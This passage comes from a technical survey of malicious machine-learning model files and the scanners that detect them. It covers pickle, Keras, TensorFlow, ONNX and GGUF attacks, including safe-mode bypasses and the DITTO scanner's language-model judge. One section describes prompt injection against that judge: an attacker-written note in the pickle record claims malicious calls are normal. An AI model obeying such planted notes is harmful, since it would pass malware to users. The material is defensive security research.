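In the third attack, the replaced module contained an altered version of `OrderedDict`, a dictionary type on PyTorch's allowlist. The altered version could run text as code. PyTorch's fixed dictionary gave no protection because its entry for `OrderedDict` pointed to this version.

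The 39 detections occurred only because the added instructions in those models applied BUILD to an ordinary dictionary, which the unpickler forbids. After Pradhan and colleagues adjusted the attack to avoid this, the unpickler stopped none of the models. Fickling's general check flagged all 3,000 malicious models, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless ones, so its result is weak evidence that it recognised the attacks.

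#### Is the victim already compromised?

The third attack works only if the victim has installed the attacker's package. An attacker who can replace part of Python's standard library on the victim's computer has little need for a malicious model, because the replacement code can run whenever any program uses the module, and the same package could alter PyTorch's allowlist or `torch.load` itself. Kellas and colleagues exclude tampering with trusted libraries from the attacks that PickleBall is meant to stop, presumably for the same reason.

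Pradhan and colleagues reply that people often follow instructions on a model's page to install packages. They found a `requirements.txt` file, which lists packages to install, in 31 of the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face. That is about 1%, but a search of the whole site returned at least 1,000 such files. The attack also splits the harmful behaviour between two downloads, the package and the model. The package might do nothing unusual until the model calls it, and the model contains only approved names, so someone who checks each download separately could miss the connection.

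The objection is largely right as a criticism of PyTorch's unpickler. No loader can guarantee safety if an attacker controls the Python installation it runs on. The other two attacks don't require that much control. The first can use a legitimate package unconnected to the attacker, and in the second, the victim may have downloaded the attacker's Python file without running it. These victims are not yet compromised, and the unpickler stopped every model in both attacks. Either attack works only if the attacker persuades the victim to turn the unpickler off, which some harmless libraries already require.

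Pradhan and colleagues propose checking where each approved standard module is stored. A module such as `collections` should come from the folder that contains Python itself, so finding it among separately installed packages is a sign of tampering. With this check, the unpickler stopped all 1,000 models in the third attack and still rejected only 54 of the 3,000 harmless ones. But an attacker who knew about the check could try to change the original file in place or disable the check from inside the package. A model hub can't run the check for its users, because the replaced module is on their computers. But it could scan the packages that a repository asks people to install, which Pradhan and colleagues also recommend.

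## Following what a pickle does with its imports

Blocklists and allowlists both judge a callable by its name, but the same callable can be harmless in one pickle and dangerous in another. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched nearly 706,000 Hugging Face models for risky functions and found 3,775 uses of `getattr`, compared with 27 of `exec` and 23 of `eval`. They examined the arguments to `getattr` and found no malicious use, so a scanner that flagged every use would have produced only false positives.

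A pickle file contains most of the information needed to tell harmless uses of an import from malicious ones. It includes the arguments to each call, and its opcodes determine where each result goes. The pickle machine has no branches, so a scanner can follow every value by going through the opcodes once, in order. The only values it can't know are the results of outside functions, because it must not call them. It can represent each result with a symbol and continue, a technique called symbolic execution.

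### Fickling's translation into Python

Fickling has its own version of the pickle machine, which writes each call down as a line of Python instead of making it. Trail of Bits demonstrated this in 2021 on a pickled list to which it had added a harmless instruction. Fickling produced this translation:

```python
_var0 = eval('print("Hello World!")')
result = [1, '2', {3: 4}]
```

The second line is the list the user expects. The first line is the addition, and `_var0` stands for whatever `eval` would return. picklescan would report only the import of `eval`, but a person reading the translation can see what the call would do.

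Fickling also checks the translation automatically. In the sample report from its PyPI documentation, it flags one call for using `eval` and for producing a result that is never used. The second finding comes from a check named UnusedVariables. A real model needs the objects that its pickle rebuilds, so a call whose result is unused was probably added for its side effects.

This is a crude test of use. In the same notation, the `print` pickle from earlier would become:

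```python
_var0 = print('hello')
result = _var0
```

Here the pickle returns the symbol as its final object, so the variable counts as used and the check doesn't flag it. An attacker can cause this deliberately. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67748* (2025) describes a pickle that performed a trivial operation on the leftover value, and Fickling then classified the file as safe. Trail of Bits' *Security Policy* calls the check "an intentionally weak, supplementary heuristic" and excludes reports that only show how to bypass it.

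All of Fickling's checks also depend on a complete translation. GitLab notes that before version 0.1.8, none of the nine analyses could detect the OBJ calls that the translation lost. Most of the other checks look at which functions a pickle imports or calls, so Qin and colleagues still class Fickling with the scanners that rely mainly on names.

### MalHug and the code inside the arguments

Many malicious pickles contain a single suspicious call, with an entire Python program as its argument. Zhao and colleagues' system, MalHug, extracts and analyses that program. It disassembles the pickle, looks for opcodes that can import or call something, and uses Fickling to translate the files that contain them. It then pulls out any code that appears as text in a function's arguments.

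MalHug examines this code with taint analysis, which checks whether data from a source reaches a particular destination, called a sink. For example, the source might be a function that returns the user's login name, and the sink a function that sends a web request. Ordinary programs use both, but a path from one to the other suggests that the program is sending the name to somebody. MalHug pairs different sources and sinks for different threats. It also uses text patterns to look for things that don't correspond to any one Python function, such as shell commands and disguised code. Liu and colleagues' PickleCloak used a method similar to MalHug's taint analysis to find gadgets in libraries.

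Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran MalHug for more than three months in 2024 on its own copy of Hugging Face. MalHug found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. Seventy-six were pickles and 15 were Keras models. It also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets.

The researchers reviewed the findings by hand and decided that some were demonstrations by other researchers. The difference between a demonstration and an attack was not always clear. One user had uploaded ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings not to download them, but the models gave a remote server control of the victim's computer.

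The study shows that the method works at the scale of a model hub, but nobody knows how many malicious models MalHug missed, because no collection of correctly labelled models existed to test it on. MalHug starts with a list of risky functions and examines only code that uses them, so it can rule out false alarms but can't catch an attack that uses an unlisted function. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. They had not yet seen disguised code in models, but expected that attackers might use it to defeat the analysis.

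### How DITTO records a pickle

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, follows the pickle's operations as well as the code in its arguments. It lets the framework's loader unpack the file and intercepts each pickle before Python runs it.

DITTO then works through the opcodes. It carries out routine ones, such as pushing a string or building a tuple, as the real machine would. When an opcode would import something outside the allowlist, call it or alter it, DITTO creates a numbered symbol that records the operation and its inputs. For the `print` pickle, the record would look roughly like this:

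```
symbol 1:  import builtins.print
symbol 2:  call symbol 1 with "hello"
```

DITTO never fetches the real `print`, so nothing appears on the screen. If a later opcode used the result of the call, that opcode's record would point back to symbol 2. DITTO can also use these links to connect a change to Python's extension registry with a later import that depends on it.

DITTO takes its allowlist from the installed version of PyTorch's weights-only unpickler and doesn't examine imports on that list any further. If an import isn't on the list, DITTO checks how the pickle uses it instead of rejecting the file outright. This is the main difference from a restricted loader, which would stop at that import.

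### Cutting the record down

The full record of a real model is long, averaging 2,995 states in Qin and colleagues' tests. (A state is one step in the record.) Nearly all of them rebuild tensors. DITTO keeps only the sensitive states and those they depend on:

```
keep     = empty set
to_visit = every sensitive or unresolved state

while to_visit is not empty:
    take one state out of to_visit
    if it is not in keep:
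        add it to keep
        add the states it depends on to to_visit
```

Suppose a pickle builds a dictionary of weights and also prints a word:

```
state 1:  import OrderedDict
state 2:  call state 1
state 3:  import print
state 4:  call state 3 with "hello"
state 5:  add weights to state 2
```

The search starts at state 4, the call to `print`, and goes back to state 3. It never reaches the other three, so DITTO drops them. If the pickle had printed the dictionary instead of "hello", state 4 would also depend on state 2, and DITTO would keep states 1 and 2 as well.

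Qin and colleagues illustrate this with a malicious model from Hugging Face that calls `eval` on a piece of code. Its record has 258 states, and DITTO keeps two, the import of `eval` and the call to it. This cut is unusually large; on average, DITTO removes 86.5% of the states and leaves 404.

### A language model gives the verdict

DITTO sends what remains to a language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights anyone can download. It instructs the language model to treat a model file as malicious if it does anything other than call functions to load the model's structure and weights. For each risky import, the language model must describe how the pickle uses it and label the intention benign, malicious or uncertain. It must also give an overall verdict, "likely benign" or "likely malicious", with reasons.

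This deals with the `getattr` problem. DITTO passes the YOLO11 model because the record shows that the pickle does nothing suspicious with the method it fetches. It also passes a weather forecasting model from ECMWF, the European weather centre, that all three rival scanners flagged. That model sets up its layers with `functools.partial`, which fills in some of a function's arguments in advance.

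### Results on 1,051 models

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. Most of the malicious ones came from the PickleBall study. They removed one file from that study's malicious group because they inspected it, ran it in isolation and found it harmless. They ran DITTO three times and averaged the results.

| Scanner | Files scanned | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 score | Seconds per file |
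|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of warnings that are correct, with recall (R), the share of malicious files that the scanner catches. The formula is 2PR / (P + R), so a scanner scores 1 only if it raises no false warnings and misses no malicious files. The error rates and F1 scores exclude files that a scanner could not open. ModelScan's F1 score of 0.776, the highest among DITTO's rivals, therefore excludes 218 of the 1,051 files, and DITTO's lead is larger than the difference in scores.

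DITTO takes about 20 times as long as picklescan, but almost all of that time is spent running the language model. Recording the pickle takes 0.17 seconds.

DITTO raised 20 false alarms over the three runs, and the researchers read them all. In 13, the record lacked the information needed to show that an operation was harmless. In the other seven, the language model's answer contradicted itself. For example, one answer described an NVIDIA model's operations as normal and identified nothing malicious, but gave the verdict "likely malicious". The output format may contribute to this because it lists the verdict before the reasons, so a language model that fills in the fields in order produces a verdict before it has generated any explanation.

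### What the cutting and the language model contribute

Qin and colleagues also ran DITTO without the cutting step, and then with two other language models.

| Version | False positives | Malicious files missed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 | 0 | 0.966 |
| The same, without cutting the record | 50 | 0 | 0.785 |
| DITTO with GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 | 0.830 |
| DITTO with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

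Without the cutting step, the language model had more information but made seven times as many false alarms. The routine states seem to have caused the increase. Eight files could not be analysed, and the longest record was about 11 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads), compared with 196,000 after cutting.

The choice of language model matters even more, because the same scanner can miss no malicious files with one model and a quarter of them with another. The 24 files that GPT-4.1-nano missed were obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message. Whether these misses count as errors depends on the definition of malicious. The files do no damage, but they break the rule in DITTO's instructions, and most users would want to know that a model file runs commands.

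The Gemini version's perfect score on the benchmark is encouraging, but it doesn't show how that version would do on harder attacks.

### Verdicts that change between runs

DITTO's record of a pickle is the same every time, but the language model's verdict on it may vary. Qin and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. This reduces variation without removing it. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers became identical only with software that kept other requests in the same batch from affecting the result. By default, DITTO uses a language model hosted by another company, so its users probably can't choose the software that runs it.

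Qin and colleagues ran DITTO three times to test for variation. It caught all 92 malicious files in every run. The number of false alarms must have varied, since the total of 20 doesn't divide evenly by three. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions repeated runs and consensus as ways to check such results. A hub could flag a file if any of several runs classified it as malicious, but this would produce more false alarms and cost more.

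Results also vary with the wording of the instructions, and Qin and colleagues report results for only one version. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that one style of prompt made language models cautious while another made them report too much. They also tended to treat common operations, such as writing a file, as malicious regardless of context.

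### Text addressed to the language model

The record contains strings that the attacker wrote, and these could include instructions to the language model, an attack called prompt injection. In a preliminary test of this attack, Qin and colleagues hid a malicious call among more than 800 harmless states and put a note in front of it claiming that the operations were a normal part of PyTorch. DITTO still caught the call and described the note as deceptive.

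That is weak evidence of resistance, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker can download the same language model and DITTO's code, then try thousands of notes in private until one works. Qin and colleagues point out that a person can always check the record, which the note can't alter. But few people would read the record of a file that DITTO had labeled "likely benign".

An attacker could also try to make the record too long for the language model to read. Qin and colleagues saw no case of this, but they didn't test files built for the purpose. A hub that fails closed would at least reject such a file.

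### Attacks unlike those in the benchmark

Zero misses among 92 files is a good result, but a scanner that missed 3% of similar attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 92. Many of the malicious files had also been public for a year or more, so the language model may have seen descriptions of them in training. Qin and colleagues don't report a test for this.

The bigger gap is in the kinds of attack the benchmark covers. It uses seven of Liu and colleagues' loading-path files but not their 133 gadgets. DITTO should at least detect a gadget's import, since it records every import outside PyTorch's allowlist. But it doesn't trace values into the library functions that a pickle calls. If a pickle called the `show_title` function from the earlier example, the record would contain that name and the word "hello", but not the call to `print` inside the library. The language model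 would have to infer what `show_title` does from its training or guess. Its training may well have covered NumPy's source code, but is less likely to have covered an obscure package's. Adding the library function's source code to the record would be an obvious improvement, though it would make the record longer.

DITTO also discards states that involve only approved callables, so it would miss an attack built entirely from them. Qin and colleagues know of no such attack using the callables on PyTorch's list, but they didn't search for one.

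### Trust in the loader

Qin and colleagues assume, without testing, that the framework is genuine and that the user knows which loading function to use. DITTO's guarantee of reading every pickle in a file therefore holds only for that loading function. Pradhan and colleagues showed that what an approved name refers to also depends on the packages installed on the computer that loads the model, and DITTO's record of the file has no information about those packages.

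## Checking Keras, TensorFlow and ONNX files

Loading or running a model file can carry out an attacker's instructions even if the file contains no pickle. Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a description of a model's layers. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, saves a graph of operations. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a graph of operations.

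People share far fewer models in these formats than in PyTorch. Of the 145,000 models that Ali and Case scanned in spring 2026, 93% were PyTorch, 3.1% ONNX and 0.8% TensorFlow or Keras. None of the 41 malicious models they found used Keras, TensorFlow or ONNX. But the scan included only about 1,200 TensorFlow and Keras models, too few to show that attackers ignore those two formats. Zhao and colleagues' larger search in 2024 found 15 malicious Keras models.

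### Code inside a Keras file

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive. The weights are in an HDF5 file (HDF5 is a general format for large scientific datasets), and a text file named `config.json` describes the layers. The entry for one layer looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "module": "keras.layers",
  "class_name": "Dense",
  "config": {"name": "output", "units": 10}
}
```

Keras imports the class `Dense` from `keras.layers` and creates a layer with ten outputs. A pickle does much the same when it names a callable and supplies the arguments. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that a text-based format is no safer in itself. Its safety depends on how strictly the loader checks the names.

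Keras also has a Lambda layer, which wraps any Python function. Keras saves the function as bytecode, the compiled form of Python code, and stores the bytecode as text. Corgea explains that when Keras loads the layer, it decodes the text, converts the bytes back into a code object and wraps that object in a function. A saved Lambda layer therefore contains the function's code, whereas a pickle normally stores only the function's name.

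A scanner can easily find a Lambda layer by its name in `config.json`. Deciding whether the layer is harmful is much harder, because the scanner has to analyse the bytecode, which can contain the loops and branches that pickles lack.

### Safe mode and its flaws

Keras loaded Lambda layers without restriction until version 2.13, which introduced `safe_mode`, a setting that is on by default and blocks stored Lambda code from loading. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned about the earlier behaviour in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024). Researchers have found many ways around `safe_mode`.

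| Flaw | Cause | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3660 | No restriction on Lambda layers | Before 2.13 |
| CVE-2025-1550 | A model could name functions from any module | Before 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | A model could misuse Keras's own functions | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 |
| CVE-2025-9906 | A model could turn safe mode off | Before 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored safe mode for HDF5 files | 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 |
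| CVE-2026-1462 | A layer loaded a TensorFlow model from outside the file | 3.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-12481 | Keras treated an unset safe mode as off | Before 3.12.3, and 3.13.0 to 3.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-12484 | A layer loaded an unrestricted pickle if safe mode was unset | 3.15.0 |

#### Names in the configuration

In CVE-2025-1550, safe mode looked for stored Python code but did little to check the names in `config.json`. If an entry named an ordinary Python function instead of a layer class, Keras accepted it. An entry naming `show_title`, the gadget from the earlier example, would have made Keras call that function as though it were a layer.

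Keras's developers responded with an allowlist of four packages, Keras itself and three companion libraries. The new check looked only at the first part of a module's name, so it approved everything inside those packages, including many Keras functions that have nothing to do with layers. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) describes how a model could use one of these functions, which downloads files, to overwrite a file on the victim's computer, such as the one that controls who may log in remotely.

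Another Keras function turns safe mode off. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-9906 Detail*, a model's configuration could call this function and then load a Lambda layer from the same archive.

Version 3.11.0 fixed both problems. GitLab reports that Keras now applies safe mode before it reads the configuration, so the configuration can no longer change the setting. Digregorio and colleagues report that anything a model imports must now belong to a class of objects that Keras is meant to save, and that the developers also blocked several internal functions by name. The class requirement is the stronger fix because it excludes most gadgets without anyone having to find them first.

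#### The older HDF5 format

Earlier versions of Keras saved the whole model, including its Lambda layers, in one HDF5 file, usually with the extension `.h5`. Keras still opens these files. Until version 3.11.3, a user could request safe mode when loading one, but Keras never passed the setting to the code that reads HDF5. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) explains that any Lambda code in the file would run without warning, so an attacker needed no special technique.

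Google's security team declined to treat this as a flaw to fix and told Digregorio and colleagues that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". Keras's developers, however, extended safe mode to HDF5 files. The person who reported the flaw had suggested that Keras raise an error whenever someone requested safe mode for such a file. That would have been simpler, but because safe mode is on by default, it would also have stopped harmless old models from loading.

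#### Layers that open other formats

Some Keras layers contain a model from another framework, and loading one starts that framework's loader. `TorchModuleWrapper` holds a PyTorch model. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* records that in versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, this layer could run an attacker's code even with safe mode on. `TFSMLayer` loads a TensorFlow model from a path given in the configuration. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) reports that it did so regardless of safe mode, and that the attacker's code would then run when someone used the model. A scanner that checks only for Lambda layers would miss both layers.

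The remaining 2026 flaws in the table arise because safe mode can be on, off or unset. The main loading function turns it on, but some other functions, including one that copies a model, leave it unset. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026), the Lambda layer treated "unset" as "off". Version 3.15.0 corrected this, but *CVE-2026-12484* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the same mistake in `TorchModuleWrapper` in that version. Someone who only calls the main loading function with its default settings avoids both mistakes, but a service that rebuilds individual layers from strangers' configurations may be exposed.

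#### Confidence in the setting

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. When shown a line of code that loaded a Keras model with safe mode off, 44 worried that it might run an attacker's code. Only 8 worried when safe mode was on. The sample was small, but the drop is large given that researchers had repeatedly bypassed safe mode.

Fixes also reach users slowly. In the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out in March 2025, users still downloaded two versions from 2023 about 2 million times in total. OSV lists both as affected by the unset-safe-mode flaw.

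### How scanners handled Keras files

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test models to Hugging Face several weeks after the relevant flaws became public. picklescan correctly reported that the Keras files were not pickles. The site also runs scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, which gave these results:

| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog |
|---|---|---|
| No Lambda layer (`.keras` and HDF5) | No issue | No issue |
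| Harmless Lambda layer (`.keras` and HDF5) | Suspicious | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (`.keras`) | No issue | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (HDF5) | No result | Unsafe |
| Attack using CVE-2025-1550 | Unsafe | No issue |
| Attack that turns safe mode off | Suspicious | No result |

Neither scanner distinguished harmless Lambda layers from malicious ones. JFrog's flagged them all, and its report on the harmless ones described code they didn't contain. Protect AI's did worse on the `.keras` files, flagging the harmless layer and passing the malicious one. The test used too few files to give error rates, but it shows that both scanners had trouble with the basic Keras attack, which led to safe mode.

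Protect AI's scanner caught the CVE-2025-1550 attack with a rule the company added after the flaw became public. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) treats this as evidence that static scanners catch only attacks that somebody has already described. That is partly fair, but the rule flags any layer from outside Keras, so it should catch attacks that use other outside functions too. It will also flag harmless models whose developers wrote their own layers.

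### Weights files that refer to other files

The weights inside a `.keras` archive can be unsafe even though they are only numbers, because HDF5 lets a file refer to data stored in another file. Keras followed such references when it loaded weights. According to GitLab's list, an attacker's weights file could point to a private file on the victim's computer, and Keras would load that file's bytes into the model as if they were weights. Safe mode didn't prevent this because it covers only the rebuilding of objects.

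The attacker still has to get the data back, either from the model's outputs or from a copy the victim saves and shares. The flaw is therefore more serious for an online service that runs strangers' models than for someone who tries a model at home.

HDF5 files can refer to outside data in several ways, and Keras's developers did not block them all at once. Their first fix missed virtual datasets, which assemble an array from pieces of other files. In versions up to 3.14.0, some functions also skipped the checks that reject links to other files. A scanner can handle all of these by checking where each array's data is stored and rejecting anything outside the archive. Ordinary models rarely need outside data, so this rule should cause few false alarms.

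A scanner should also check the declared size of each array. One advisory describes a file of 100 to 400 kilobytes with a declared array size of 50 million by 50 million numbers. At four bytes per number, Keras would try to reserve 10 petabytes of memory and crash.

### TensorFlow graphs as programs

TensorFlow's format, SavedModel, is a folder that contains the weights and a graph. The graph lists operators and shows how results pass between them. Most operators do arithmetic on arrays, but some read or write files or send messages over a network. TensorFlow's developers included these operators because a model may need to load a word list or restore its weights, and large training runs spread the work over many computers.

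A graph can't import a Python function by name as a pickle can, but it may still let an attacker run code. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 301* points out that an operator that writes files can overwrite a file that the computer later runs. TensorFlow's security policy, as reproduced in the Chromium browser's source code, tells users to assume that loading a stranger's graph "effectively executes arbitrary code".

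Scanners read the operators' names from the graph and compare them with a blocklist. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a model scanner, has one entry for operators such as `WriteFile` and another, *PAIT TF 302*, for operators such as `ReadFile`, which it treats as suspicious. ModelScan's settings file also lists `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. What these operators do is obvious from their names, so this check catches only careless attackers.

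### TensorAbuse

In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for operators whose names don't reveal what they can do. They called the resulting attack TensorAbuse.

The researchers first identified TensorFlow's persistent functions, which remain in the graph when someone saves the model. An attacker can't use the others, because they exist only in the program that built the model. Version 2.15.0 had 1,083 persistent functions. The researchers then used language models to classify each function's capabilities, such as file access or network messaging.

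They built four attacks from 20 of these functions. One reveals the victim's network address, one leaks files, one runs code of the attacker's choice and one gives the attacker a command line on the victim's computer. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan detected none of the attacks. The result for TensorFlow Hub is unsurprising, since Digregorio and colleagues found no documented scanning there.

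Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, later built a similar search with AI agents. They looked for operators that could read or write files, or send or receive data, and used what they found to build two further attacks.

#### The 2026 retest

Ali and Case tested the four TensorAbuse attacks against newer scanners. picklescan and Fickling don't support SavedModel, but the other two open-source scanners raised warnings.

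| Attack | ModelScan 0.8.8 | ModelAudit 0.2.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Network address exposure | No relevant warning | Warned about checkpoint operators |
| File leak | Warned about remote-call operators | Warned about checkpoint operators |
| Code execution | No relevant warning | Warned about checkpoint operators |
| Command-line access | Warned about remote-call operators | Warned about checkpoint operators |

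Ali and Case counted none of these warnings as detections, because both scanners gave the same warnings for harmless models that contained the same operators. This is clearly right for ModelAudit, because ordinary models also contain checkpoint operators to save and restore weights, so warnings about them are almost no evidence of an attack.

The decision is harder to defend for ModelScan. Remote-call operators run work on another computer, and a finished model downloaded to classify images has little need for them. A company might reasonably reject any model that contains one. Ali and Case don't report how often harmless models use these operators, so we can't judge how useful the warning is.

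ModelShield, Ali and Case's dynamic analysis tool, detected all four attacks, as did RE-MOAT, a similar tool that Digregorio and colleagues built for their 2026 paper. Both tools have to run the model on an input as well as load it, because TensorAbuse takes effect when the model makes a prediction.

#### Checking the arguments

Zhu and colleagues also proposed a static defence. As Ali and Case describe it, the scanner would find operators that an attacker could exploit and inspect their parameters, such as file paths and network addresses. It would pass an operator that reads a word list from the model's own folder, but not the same operator reading a private login key.

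This works when the path is plain text in the graph. But TensorFlow also has operators that join and edit text, so a graph can assemble a path while it runs, perhaps from part of the user's input. Graphs can also contain branches and loops. If a scanner can't determine a path, it has to fail open or fail closed, as it does with a pickle whose import it can't identify.

### ONNX

ONNX also stores a graph, but its standard operators only perform calculations and handle data. None of them writes a file or opens a network connection. Digregorio and colleagues therefore consider arbitrary code execution unlikely. They note that the developers of scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, describe ONNX as their "most secure solution" for sharing models.

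The restriction reduces flexibility. Converting a scikit-learn model to ONNX discards its original Python class and any custom code, and the converter doesn't support many types of model. The converted model is also much better suited to making predictions than to further training.

Large ONNX models also carry a risk outside the standard operators, because they keep their weights in separate files and the main file gives the path to each one. Versions of the `onnx` package before 1.13.0 let such a path lead outside the model's folder (CVE-2022-25882), which exposed private files in much the same way as the HDF5 references in Keras. The first fix was incomplete, and attackers could bypass it in versions up to 1.15.0 (CVE-2024-27318). A scanner can check these paths without running anything if it resolves shortcuts and parent-folder references as the loader would.

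Developers can also extend ONNX with custom operators. The model file contains only the operator's name, and the code is in a separate compiled library that the user has to load. A scanner that finds an unfamiliar operator can warn that the model needs extra code, but checking that code requires examining the library. TensorFlow has custom operators too, and Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300* recommends reviewing their code and accepting them only from trusted sources.

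Finally, a file can exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Software that runs ONNX models is mostly compiled code, in which a malformed file may trigger a memory error before any operator runs. Checking the file's list of operators would not reveal this. Dynamic analysis may also miss it, since Ali and Case acknowledge that such a file could crash the program without any behaviour their tool would recognise. The scanner can reject files that break the format's rules, but the main protection is to keep the software up to date.

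### Which scanner covers which format

| Format | picklescan and Fickling | ModelScan | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | No | Yes | Yes |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | No | Yes | Yes |
| ONNX | No | No | Yes |

ModelAudit covers the most formats of the four scanners. Its ONNX check looks for custom operators and examines the external data files a model refers to. The broad coverage also helps with pickles in unusual containers. Of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models, 22 were not plain pickle files. ModelAudit caught all 22, while picklescan and Fickling each caught 14 and ModelScan caught 9. But supporting a format means only that the scanner can open it, as ModelAudit's warnings about checkpoint operators show.

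### Could an allowlist work here?

An allowlist looks more practical for graphs than for pickles, because the set of operators is limited. A small team could review TensorFlow's 1,083 persistent functions and then check additions in each new version. Reviewers would not have to guess which other libraries the victim had installed, unless a model used custom operators.

A list of approved operators would have to include some that can also do harm. A scanner that excluded the checkpoint operators would reject ordinary models, but a graph can use those operators to read and write files. Keras has the same problem with `StringLookup`, a standard layer that converts words into numbers. Its configuration can contain the word list or give a file path or web address to read it from. GitLab records that a malicious model could use this to read local files or send requests from the victim's computer,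 even with safe mode on.

The allowlist therefore needs rules about arguments as well as names. For `StringLookup`, a scanner could require the word list to be inside the archive, which the developer of a harmless model can easily arrange. TensorFlow's checkpoint operators are harder to check because they normally receive their path from the loader. A scanner would have to accept paths from the loader and fixed paths inside the model's folder, and reject any path that the graph computes. ONNX needs only the check on external data paths, because its standard operators don't take file paths.

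## Checking GGUF files

People who run language models on their own computers usually download them as GGUF files. The llama.cpp project, which develops software for running such models, introduced the format in August 2023, according to The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*. Many GGUF files hold quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Developers often release only a model's full-precision weights, so many of the GGUF files people use were made by third parties.

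### The layout of a GGUF file

The format's specification, which Debian's *gguf.md* reproduces, puts the parts of a file in this order:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters "GGUF", the format version, and the numbers of tensors and metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named values, such as the model's architecture, vocabulary and chat template |
| Tensor table | The name, dimensions, number type and position of each tensor |
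| Tensor data | The weights |

A metadata value can be a number, a boolean, a string or an array. GGUF has no instructions that make the loader import or call a function, whereas pickle has opcodes for this. A GGUF file also has no graph of operations, unlike TensorFlow and ONNX files. It only names an architecture, such as "llama", and the program that runs the model supplies the code for it. For these reasons people call GGUF a data format. The specification mentions adding a graph as a future extension, which would give scanners operators to check.

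Each tensor has to start at a multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another value. Zero bytes fill the gaps. For a position p and an alignment A, the next allowed position is:

p + (A − p mod A) mod A

Suppose the tensor table ends at byte 1,000. The tensor data then starts at byte 1,024, after 24 bytes of padding. If the first tensor has 100 numbers of 4 bytes each, it takes up 400 bytes, and the second tensor starts 416 bytes into the data, after 16 bytes of padding. If the second tensor has 50 numbers of the same size, it ends 616 bytes into the data. The last weight then ends at byte 1,640 of the file, and at most 24 bytes of padding should follow it.

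An attacker can append an entire program after the last tensor in a GGUF file, and the model will still load and work normally. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that programs such as llama.cpp read only the ranges that the header and the tensor table point to. The appended program can't start by itself, because the loader never reads it. The Safetensors loader is stricter and rejects any file that its tensors don't fill exactly.

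### Malformed fields and memory errors

Whoever writes a GGUF file chooses all the lengths and counts in it. If a parser written in C or C++ uses these numbers without checking them, it can write outside the memory it reserved, which sometimes lets an attacker run code.

For example, a parser that stored sizes in a single byte couldn't hold a number above 255. If a file declared an array of 65 numbers of 4 bytes each, the total of 260 bytes would overflow to 4. The parser would reserve 4 bytes, copy in 260 and overwrite whatever came next in memory. The same mistake is possible with GGUF's 64-bit lengths, but it takes much larger numbers. A parser might also reserve room for four dimensions, the most the specification allows a tensor, and then read however many the file declares.

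A static checker can catch many such files without knowing about any particular bug. For instance, no string can be longer than the rest of the file, and no tensor can extend past the file's end. But a file that follows every rule might still trigger a bug elsewhere in the program.

The checker is itself a parser and can have the same faults. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face user, Lionhearrtt, reported a 44-byte file as suspicious. Someone replied that it was a security researcher's demonstration of missing limits in llama.cpp's Python reader. The C++ parser limits string length and array size, but by this account the Python reader does not. The file's tags describe a denial of service rather than code execution, but that could still stall a scanner built on the Python reader.

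### The chat template

A language model receives one continuous text, so a program has to turn the messages of a conversation into that text and mark who wrote each one. The chat template does this. It is a small program in Jinja2, a language for generating text, and GGUF files store it in the metadata under `tokenizer.chat_template`. The software that runs the model applies it to every prompt. A simple template might work like this:

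```
for each message in the conversation:
    write the sender's role
    write the text of the message
write "Answer briefly."
```

The user doesn't see the last sentence in the chat window, but the model receives it. Real templates can be hundreds of lines long and contain conditions, for example to describe the tools a model may use. A GGUF file can therefore contain a program, although the format stores it as text.

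#### The flaw in llama-cpp-python

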